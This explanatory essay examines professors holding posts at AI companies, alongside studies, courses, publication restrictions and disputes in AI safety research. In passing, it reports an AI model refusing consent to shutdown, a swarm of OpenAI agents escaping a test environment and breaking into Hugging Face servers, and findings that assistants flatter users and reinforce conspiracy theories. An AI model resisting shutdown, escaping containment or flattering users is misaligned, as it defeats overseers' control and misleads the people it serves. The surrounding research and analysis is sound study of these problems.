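Duvenaud spent about 17 months at Anthropic, where he led a team of five that designed tests the company had promised under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the precautions it requires for more capable models. An academic can propose such tests, but the company decides which ones to apply to its unreleased models, and Duvenaud's post put him close to that decision. In 2024 he also published papers on other subjects, including one on teaching a model to estimate how much it doesn't know.

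Duvenaud is now back in Toronto after what the University of Toronto's *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* calls an extended sabbatical, so in his case the university did get back a professor with experience of how a frontier developer tests its models. His recent work is mostly about society as a whole. In a 2025 report, he and five co-authors argue that people could gradually lose influence as machines replace them at work, in decision-making and even in friendships, without any AI system seizing power. He also advises the Canadian government on AI safety.

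Samuel Bowman's leave has lasted much longer. It began in the summer of 2022. According to an NYU page, he was on leave "through at least 2025" and spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. He continued to advise research at NYU but accepted no new students. Another NYU page gave spring 2025 as the earliest end date. By November 2025, Bowman simply called it a "long-term leave" on his website, and a Foresight Institute biography online in September 2026 included the phrase "when I was active at NYU".

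Bowman has been on leave from NYU for more than four years, while MIT normally allows at most two. He is still formally an associate professor, so a count of resignations would miss him, but he is effectively unavailable to NYU students looking for an adviser. His early years at Anthropic were closer to a dual appointment than his recent ones, since he led NYU's Alignment Research Group until 2024.

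Anca Dragan announced her leave from Berkeley in a talk called *Optimized Misalignment*, after eight years as a professor there. She had worked on alignment through robotics, because a robot that misreads what people want causes trouble immediately. As AI systems became more capable, she decided to contribute to alignment work in industry as well. She became Google DeepMind's director for AI safety and alignment, and her biography on the conference site Underline describes her as on leave to do that job. The post gave her a whole safety organisation to direct, beyond internal access for her own projects.

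Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, joined OpenAI in 2022, planning to work on alignment for a year. He wrote on his blog that he would keep 30% of his time for running the university's quantum information centre and for his students and postdocs, then return to full-time academic work. Few researchers in this field have published such a figure. A year at a company can leave students with more of their adviser's time than some permanent dual appointments do, since LeCun kept only 20% for NYU.

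### Tracing a reply to its training data

Language models sometimes give alarming replies for reasons that readers can't tell from the words alone. An Anthropic assistant, when asked whether it consented to being shut down, said no because it enjoyed living and learning. It might have been imitating science fiction, or it might have reasoned that it couldn't pursue any goal once switched off. These explanations have very different consequences for safety.

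Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the explanation in the training data. They asked how much more likely the reply would become if the model saw one extra copy of a given passage in training. Retraining a large model for every passage would cost far too much, so they estimated the answer with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

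influence of passage z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the logarithm of the reply's probability, and L(z) is the model's error on the passage. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the effect of each parameter on that error. The matrix H describes how the average error over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H, with the minus sign, estimates how the extra copy would shift the parameters, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in f. With a score of 1, one extra copy would make the reply about 2.7 times as likely.

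H is very large because it has one row and one column for every parameter, which makes it hard to work with. The largest model anyone had studied this way had 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues treated each layer separately and replaced its part of H with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two replacements have about a million each. Their method was about as accurate as the standard one and far faster.

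The shortcut came from a university, where Grosse and James Martens developed the basic version, K-FAC, and published it in 2015 to speed up the training of neural networks. Other researchers refined it in 2018, and Grosse later used it at Anthropic for a purpose unrelated to training speed. Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, who led the 2023 paper, all listed the University of Toronto as an affiliation.

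They studied four Anthropic research models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. In the smallest model, the passages that most influenced the shutdown reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about coalition politics in Israel. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

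No single passage explained much. No passage scored as high as 1 for any of the eight replies whose scores the paper plots, so the replies seem to draw on a great many texts. Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing comes more from imitation than from sophisticated planning. That is fairly reassuring, but the four models they analysed had not yet had the final training that produces an assistant, and all were smaller than the model that gave the reply. The method also ignores some parts of the network.

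Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this study on these models, because it required their weights, their training text and a large amount of computing power. Even with the company's resources, the team could search only a fraction of the text. But *Usable XAI* (2024) applied the same method to openly available models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models further on known texts, then checked whether the method could identify which text lay behind a given output.

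Universities can use the technique, but to explain something a model learned in its original training, they need the original data, which most developers keep private even when they release the weights. A model with public training data would remove most of this obstacle, but it would have to be quite large, because some of the more abstract connections appeared only in Anthropic's biggest model.

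### Studying 1.5 million private conversations

An open model would not have been enough for the second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined how often an AI assistant might weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Duvenaud and his three co-authors analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, using automated methods designed to protect users' privacy.

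They looked for conversations in which the assistant, for example, reinforced a conspiracy theory, passed absolute moral judgements, or wrote messages to a partner that the user then sent word for word. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. These risks were rare in software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, and much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

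Even at low rates, the paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. These figures measure potential for harm, and the rates of observed harm were lower.

A university couldn't have done the study, mainly because these cases are so rare. At the same rate, a researcher who collected 10,000 conversations from volunteers would expect to find about eight with a severe risk of distorting reality, too few to compare one topic with another. Volunteers would probably also hold back their most personal conversations, the ones that matter most here. A university could recruit more people, but it couldn't easily get a complete week of ordinary use.

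Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that trains its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. This finding is awkward for any developer, and Anthropic's data made it possible to publish. It is close to project D in the example from Yue's model, the embarrassing safety finding that a company would never choose to produce. One published paper is enough to disprove "never", but it doesn't show how many similar findings companies leave unpublished.

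Duvenaud had left Anthropic 14 months before these conversations took place, so a university researcher can contribute to a study of a company's internal data without being on its payroll at the time. His job there may still have helped, because he and Mrinank Sharma, the lead author, had written a paper together while he worked there on why AI assistants tell people what they want to hear. Readers without such contacts can't check the results on the same conversations.

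### Courses taught by company researchers

Grosse taught a graduate course on AI alignment at Toronto in the winter of 2024. According to its introduction, *About This Course*, it was, to his knowledge, only the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, and all but one of the others had started within the previous six months. The first half used idealised models of very powerful AI systems, and the second covered practical methods for language models. Many of the field's founding ideas were scattered across the internet, and Grosse lectured on the topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers.

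Barak's course at Harvard began in autumn 2025. It received 274 expressions of interest, according to the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, and enrolled about 65 students. Applicants had to reproduce a published result in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. Students later repeated a well-known safety experiment with a small change, then finished with a research project, for which a group could claim about $500 in costs. One group, listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

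Many safety papers report that a method worked. Rinberg concluded that academics can contribute by testing how well such results hold up and where they fail. This work needs patience more than internal access, and students can do it as coursework.

The course also shows how one dual appointee handled a conflict of interest in the classroom. The syllabus, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), disclosed Barak's OpenAI job, encouraged students to use models from several companies, and invited anyone uncomfortable to contact him, other staff or the administration. It added that he would consider the course a success if its graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

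Balance remained a problem despite the disclosure. In a post during the semester, *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak wrote that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew that company's methods best. He did look beyond his own employer, but eight of the ten guest lecturers named in the syllabus worked for frontier developers (four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind). The other two came from the independent organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

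Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5, well above their department's average of 3.99, according to Harvard (2025), and many singled out the guest speakers. One student complained that the course took the industry's work on AI safety "as gospel", and that recording the lectures for YouTube discouraged controversy. In summarizing the feedback, Rinberg also reported a fairly strong wish for more time to challenge the speakers. However, 27 of the 29 students who answered said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, so few seem to have felt silenced. Bias in the choice of topics and speakers is harder to detect from a survey, because students don't know what was left out.

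There were slight signs of a conflict of commitment too. Barak scored above the department's average for enthusiasm and encouraging discussion, but below it for accessibility outside class (4.04 against 4.27) and useful feedback on assignments (3.94 against 4.37). One student found him "pretty checked-out" in the second half of the semester and credited a teaching assistant with most of the work, while others praised his office hours. This is weak evidence, because only 24 students answered the question about access and 16 the one about feedback, and professors with a single job also have busy semesters.

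Without dual appointments, students might have no teacher rather than a distracted one. According to 爱范儿, students told The Atlantic that some courses had been cancelled at short notice because the professor had gone on leave to an AI company. Barak's course, by contrast, ran again in autumn 2026. Barak (2026) lists lectures by John Schulman, Nicholas Carlini and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticised the company. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on the mathematics of AI safety recommends lecture notes from three similar courses, including Grosse's and Barak's.

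### What students and companies gain

Of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans, 18 said that Barak's course had affected their future studies or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". The students had chosen a safety course, so many were probably already inclined toward safety work, and the survey doesn't show how many will work at companies.

Cem Anil's career suggests a common path from a PhD to a company. He completed his PhD at Toronto under Grosse and Hinton and now works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to his University of Toronto page. Anthropic gained a researcher who already knew its work, and he got experience with models that few PhD students see. But students at other universities won't have him as a professor unless he returns to academia. Some of Dragan's former students instead became professors at universities including MIT and Princeton,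 where they run alignment groups. She trained them before she joined Google DeepMind, so they are evidence of what a professor can contribute without a company post.

Ideas from the classroom may also reach a company. Barak's students wrote their own rules for how an AI model should behave, and he said some of the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's Model Spec. He valued hearing from people outside the "SF bubble", including law students. A company that hires a professor full-time loses this contact with students, who have no reason to share its assumptions.

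### Hinton's departure and Kolter's oversight role

Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for ten years. He was 75 and an emeritus professor at Toronto when he left Google in May 2023. After The New York Times reported his resignation, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He added that he had not left to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

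He had been taking Google's interests into account himself, which is what a positive w represents in the extended version of Yue's model. His explanation doesn't suggest that Google had silenced him. University rules that forbid a company to restrict a professor's academic publications can't stop the professor from feeling loyal to colleagues at the company. Disclosure wouldn't have helped much either, since people already knew where he worked.

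Hinton also had little to lose by resigning. He was past the usual retirement age, had sold a company to Google, and was famous enough that newspapers would report what he said. A 35-year-old with a mortgage, unvested shares and a student who depends on the company's models has much more to lose. Hinton's case therefore shows that a dual appointment can inhibit even a very secure person, but it is probably weak evidence about how often less secure people speak out.

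Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, oversees OpenAI's decisions rather than doing research for the company. He joined its board in August 2024, and OpenAI announced the following month that he would chair its safety and security committee, which can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. This role may give him more influence over a release than a staff researcher has, but it doesn't give him data for papers, and as a director he has a duty to keep the company's information confidential.

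### Departures and arrivals in 2026

Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and then decided to stay. He was due to leave Illinois this autumn, according to *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. He may not be the first tenured philosopher to leave academia for an AI company. A reader commented on the post that Lisa Miracchi Titus had already given up a tenured job at the University of Denver to work at Meta. Levinstein's decision fits Gonzalez's forecast, but Duvenaud's return contradicts it, and two cases are too few to show which is more typical.

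The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto to work in OpenAI's safety division, according to Tiku. He is 38 and has won his field's top prize, so he could return to almost any university. His research topic at OpenAI is not yet clear. A theoretical problem might require only time, which a research grant could also provide. If he works on the company's unreleased models, the job will give him access that his academic standing would not.

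Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, two of the economists AI companies hired this year, are working at Anthropic while on leave from their universities. Their research on jobs is somewhat outside the other researchers' technical safety work. Anthropic can offer them records of how people use Claude, but these may be less useful for forecasting unemployment than they sound. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May, told Tiku that researchers can't tell from usage data whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. They would have to watch an employer redesign its whole workflow, she said. An economist at a university could do that without joining an AI company.

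Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on workers, expects the new recruits to press for the release of more data. She also warned that the public would lose something if the recruits couldn't speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have people's trust. Jones already speaks in several roles. In July the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, named him to a task force on AI, where Anthropic said he serves as an independent expert. In October he lectured on the economics of AI in Barak's course at Harvard. By Bosten and Kleinberg's strict standard, Jones has a conflict of interest on the task force however fair his advice is, because that advice could help or hurt the company he works for.

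## Which safety questions are studied and which results are published

Finding out whether companies as a group study different safety questions from universities requires sorting a large number of papers by topic and employer, because a few careers are too little evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) did this for papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford and the University of Washington). All four authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project and argue that companies should give outsiders more data, so their counting method deserves a close look.

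### How the survey sorted papers

The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so the team added research, including blog posts, from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, but did not do the same for Meta or the universities. A short post by Anthropic could therefore count as a paper, while a similar post by a Berkeley laboratory probably would not.

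A keyword search for words like "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" removed about half of the collection. The team then used an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. The team reports no check of these labels against human judgement. Because each paper could have only one label, a study that tests a chatbot for racial bias had to go under either testing or ethics. The alignment category also includes work that makes models more helpful, so some of its papers are as much about improving products as about preventing harm.

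Credit for each paper was split by authorship, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. On this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. About one in eight university papers dealt with safety, compared with one in six company papers.

This method handles dual affiliation badly because it assigns each author to a single institution. Authors with an affiliation on the list of eleven were counted there, and all others were counted under the first affiliation they gave. Toronto and Harvard weren't on the list, so if Roger Grosse named both Toronto and Anthropic on a paper, his share went to Anthropic, and if Boaz Barak named both Harvard and OpenAI, his went to OpenAI. A Stanford professor with a second post at NVIDIA counted only for Stanford. The paper gives no rule for authors like Yann LeCun, whose two employers were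 both on the list. Yue would have scored all of these authors as half company and half university.

Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship between the companies and the six universities they studied. Bosten and Kleinberg found more collaboration in language processing, where about nine in ten papers with company involvement also had ties to a non-commercial institution. Strauss and colleagues' counting rule may explain part of the difference. Under it, a paper by one person with two affiliations looks like the work of one institution, and co-authors at universities outside the six don't count as academic partners.

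### What companies and universities studied

The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. It includes work on systematic errors that vary with race, gender or income, for example when a model helps screen job applicants.

The paper's harshest criticism is that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI products in use. The team searched all the papers, not only the safety ones, for keywords in eight areas. About 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched. The table shows the counts as rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

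| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The universities' lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. In the other five areas combined, companies are slightly ahead, at about 29 papers per 1,000 against 22. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so the medical total could include a paper on summarising hospital notes. Yue found that company involvement went with less medical research overall, which may explain the medical gap better than reluctance to study risks does. "Severe neglect"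 is therefore too strong for companies alone, although they published only six papers on behaviour in five years.

More recent surveys cover the whole field without separating companies from universities. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 18% to 1%. Some years had fewer than 50 papers, so their shares are unstable, but the overall change is large. This change also affects the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, who pooled five years of papers. If companies published a larger share of their papers late in that period than universities did, part of the difference in their topics is due to when the papers were published.

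*Brainrot* (2026) counted over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022, and argues that the field overlooks addiction and the loss of skills. Strauss and colleagues likewise found no papers from companies or universities on addiction or on relationships with AI. Because universities have the same gap, it is poor evidence that companies are avoiding these topics.

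### Priorities, access or people

A company's safety research might differ from a university's for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for a professor with a dual appointment. If the difference comes from the company's priorities, the professor's topics will change during company time. If it comes from internal access, the professor will be able to study topics that were impossible before, as would any outsider with the same access. If it is a selection effect, where companies attract people with certain interests, the professor would have studied the same questions anyway.

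Access to models and data explains the companies' alignment research fairly well, because testing a change in training requires a model to train, but it doesn't explain the shortage of research on products in use. Companies have the usage logs and incident reports, so they should lead in that area if access were the only factor. Strauss and colleagues think commercial interests discourage this research, since the logs can reveal bias or manipulation that companies don't want to publicize. Alternatively, companies may do this research but not publish it.

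Research on how companies handle responsible AI in practice is another case where access doesn't predict who does the work. Of 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), 87% had academic authors and about 20% had company authors. Most relied on talking to practitioners instead of observing them, although a company employee could watch them work. But some employees say they have little more internal access than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

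There is some evidence, from AI research as a whole, that company priorities influence what researchers study. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found Microsoft strong in research on code and Google in speech recognition and translation, which matches what the two companies sell. But the match could also come from hiring, since a company that sells translation hires people who already work on it.

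Anca Dragan worked on alignment at Berkeley for years before she joined Google DeepMind, so her choice of topic can't be attributed to the company. Strauss and colleagues trace much of the companies' alignment research to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity, and say this philosophy later spread to university centres. Transformer describes a paper whose authors worry that a small, close-knit group of safety researchers may read too much into signs of "rogue" AI behaviour. If they are right, moving these researchers back to universities would not remove the bias.

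Access probably explains much of the alignment research, and company priorities probably explain much of how little researchers say about products, though more than one factor can affect the choice of topic. None of these surveys followed researchers from before they joined a company, so they can't confirm either explanation.

### Publication review at Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in spring 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication review. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release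 of AI Research* (2025).

Hiding a fault matters more for safety than delaying a paper to protect a commercial lead. Researchers also said that Google DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind replied that the changes saved researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. It also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This may well be true, but the company could still have blocked a few papers that mattered more.

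Most of the scientists' accounts were anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, had published a signed one a month earlier in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). Carlini left Google DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. To outsiders, Carlini seemed to be publishing normally, but only by forcing papers through "regardless of what the rules say". This is first-hand testimony about research close to safety, but Carlini chose not to describe any particular dispute, so readers can't judge whether the company had good reasons.

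Carlini then joined Anthropic for a year, after more than twenty hours of conversations with people there, because he believed it treats safety as something to publish and not as a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others could get the same assurances. A famous professor negotiating a dual appointment might get them, but an assistant professor has less bargaining power.

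Publication counts only weakly support these accounts. In Strauss and colleagues' data, Google DeepMind's output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where company review could not have caused the decline.

Counts of published papers also miss changes made to the text before publication. In 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described an extra check at Google for papers on "sensitive topics". A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on recommendation software. A paper revised this way still appears in publication databases, but readers can't see what it said before.

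### OpenAI's economists and Carson's papers

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2025 over research on AI's economic effects. WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more guarded about studies of possible harm, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least two members of the economics team left. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Cunningham then joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Gizmodo reported.

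After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The company did not deny in either reply that it had become more cautious. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company, but a university economist can publish a forecast of job losses without offering a remedy.

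A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that during the review, policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. The employee said the review also affected which projects people started, because few wanted to spend months on a paper they might not be able to release. This account needs some caution because the employee was anonymous and Transformer's main funder also pays for a great deal of independent safety research. But it is consistent with Obsolete's report that Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

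Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He compared their position to working for Exxon and wanting to write freely about climate change. He didn't blame the companies, which he said are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he considered it a loss to society.

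Carson's statement is evidence that companies have blocked some papers. He didn't name the companies, say how many papers there were or describe their findings, and a company may hold back a paper because it is weak. He also chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he has ties to the industry, though it is hard to see how the remark would serve his backers. His phrase "former academics" suggests people who left their universities entirely, but he may have been including people on leave.

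In the same article, Google and OpenAI representatives defended their economic research as useful to decision-makers. Jack Clark of Anthropic said its research produces better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI, but neither he nor the others addressed blocked papers.

### Why blocked work is hard to count

Publication databases include only released papers, so two companies that each publish 100 safety papers look the same even if one blocked two papers and the other blocked fifty. A company's own review records would help, but they could also be misleading.

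Suppose researchers at a company have ten awkward findings in a year and submit them all for review. The company blocks five. The next year the review becomes stricter, and the researchers, expecting refusals, submit only the two mildest of another ten awkward findings. The company blocks both. It has now blocked two papers instead of five, even though the public can read none of that year's awkward findings, down from five the year before.

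Testimony is also incomplete. People who leave in frustration have a reason to speak, satisfied colleagues seldom write about an uneventful review, and confidentiality terms may prevent both from speaking. Universities also leave results unpublished, such as when an experiment fails or a student graduates before writing it up. A fair comparison would need to measure how often companies and universities each leave results unpublished. A confidential survey could ask safety researchers how many finished projects they never released, how many they dropped in advance, and why. The answers would depend on memory but would give a rough rate.

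### Unflattering results that companies released

Companies do publish findings that embarrass them. Strauss and colleagues list several, including a 2023 paper on flattery whose authors included David Duvenaud and Samuel Bowman. It found that people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes rate a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. Another study on the list found that more training on human feedback can make some behaviour worse, for example by making models express stronger political views. Researchers who tested Google DeepMind's models for dangerous capabilities gave persuasion the highest risk score of the areas they examined.

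In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This disclosure is a less convincing example of openness, because Hugging Face could have made the incident public itself.

Some alarming results may also help a company. Transformer argues that warnings about catastrophic risk let developers present themselves as the responsible people to build powerful AI. In Yue's terms, a finding that a model is dangerously capable might have positive value to the firm, while a finding that it gives bad medical advice has negative value. The research on flattery doesn't fit this explanation, since flattery makes a model look unreliable rather than powerful. The published examples therefore show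 that companies have no general ban on publishing bad news, but not that they publish a representative share of it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The report said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

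The researchers disputed this in public, ABC News reported. Korbak said the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and described a breach of trust. It hasn't said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

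None of the three was reported to hold a university post. But a professor employed by OpenAI for half the week would presumably owe it the same duty of confidentiality, including on university days. Academics routinely show unfinished results to colleagues elsewhere for criticism. By OpenAI's account, a professor could lose the company post for doing this outside its procedures, even with good intentions, while by the researchers' account, even contact that the company had assigned could lead to dismissal. A cautious professor who is unsure what is allowed will withhold more from students and outside evaluators than the rules may require.

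A university salary would make dismissal by the company easier to manage financially, but tenure can't restore internal access. A PhD student whose thesis depends on the adviser's access could lose more than the adviser does.

### METR's redacted assessment

A month later, METR published a study that shows how much a company can remove even from an outside assessment it has agreed to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

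*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI development could be dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive applies without seeing the evidence.

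METR published an unwelcome conclusion despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its public report in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

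Earlier reviews were published with fewer cuts. In May, METR (2026) published its view that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). That review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had far deeper access. Deeper access may lead to more redaction because there is more to protect, but with so few cases this is only a guess.

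A professor with a dual appointment could see the same kind of material as METR, but might not be able to tell readers what is missing. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If publication review removes the best evidence from an employee's paper, the published version may just look weak. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. By that standard, a professor on its payroll could not serve as an independent evaluator of its models.

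### Influence before any appointment

Companies may also affect research by people they don't employ. Stephen Casper, now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that knowing technology companies are hiring can narrow research agendas and policy recommendations. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had some idea of a future working for Anthropic.

This is one person's impression of one corridor, and Casper didn't give an example of a project that somebody had avoided. But a student who hopes for a job at Anthropic might plausibly choose topics that the company values. That hope could draw the student towards alignment research that is useful to everybody, but it could also discourage a paper that attacks Anthropic's safety claims.

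Funding and fashion can also influence which questions researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders, according to the publication Transformer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students and funders had pushed some language-processing academics to embrace the field. Neither claim shows that the topic was a bad choice, and students may have been drawn to it out of interest.

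In May 2026 Casper pledged never to work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. If so, professors would have a reason to seek company posts even if they didn't want the money or access to the companies' models. The pledge removes one incentive for him to please these companies, the prospect of a job. But he compared avoiding the industry entirely to being "a fish who doesn't want to swim in water", and he would still accept AI companies' money through a third party, partly because federal funding has become uncertain.

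The interest is almost impossible to record for researchers who make no such pledge. A PhD student who might apply to Anthropic in two years has nothing to declare to a journal, unlike a professor who receives a salary from the company or owns shares in it.

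## Evidence from medicine on industry ties and disclosure

Many medical journals require authors to declare a company salary or shares, and most reports of clinical trials name the funder. Researchers can therefore compare trials by funder, and they have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. AI safety has nothing similar, so medicine is the closest well-studied case.

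Medical researchers and AI safety researchers have much the same incentives. A medical researcher often needs a company's drug and money, just as a safety researcher may need a developer's unreleased model, and in both cases the results can affect the company's sales. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry pays for an estimated 70% of trials, according to figures cited in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024).

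### Company funding and trial results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is the best-known summary of this research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues published the review in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would.

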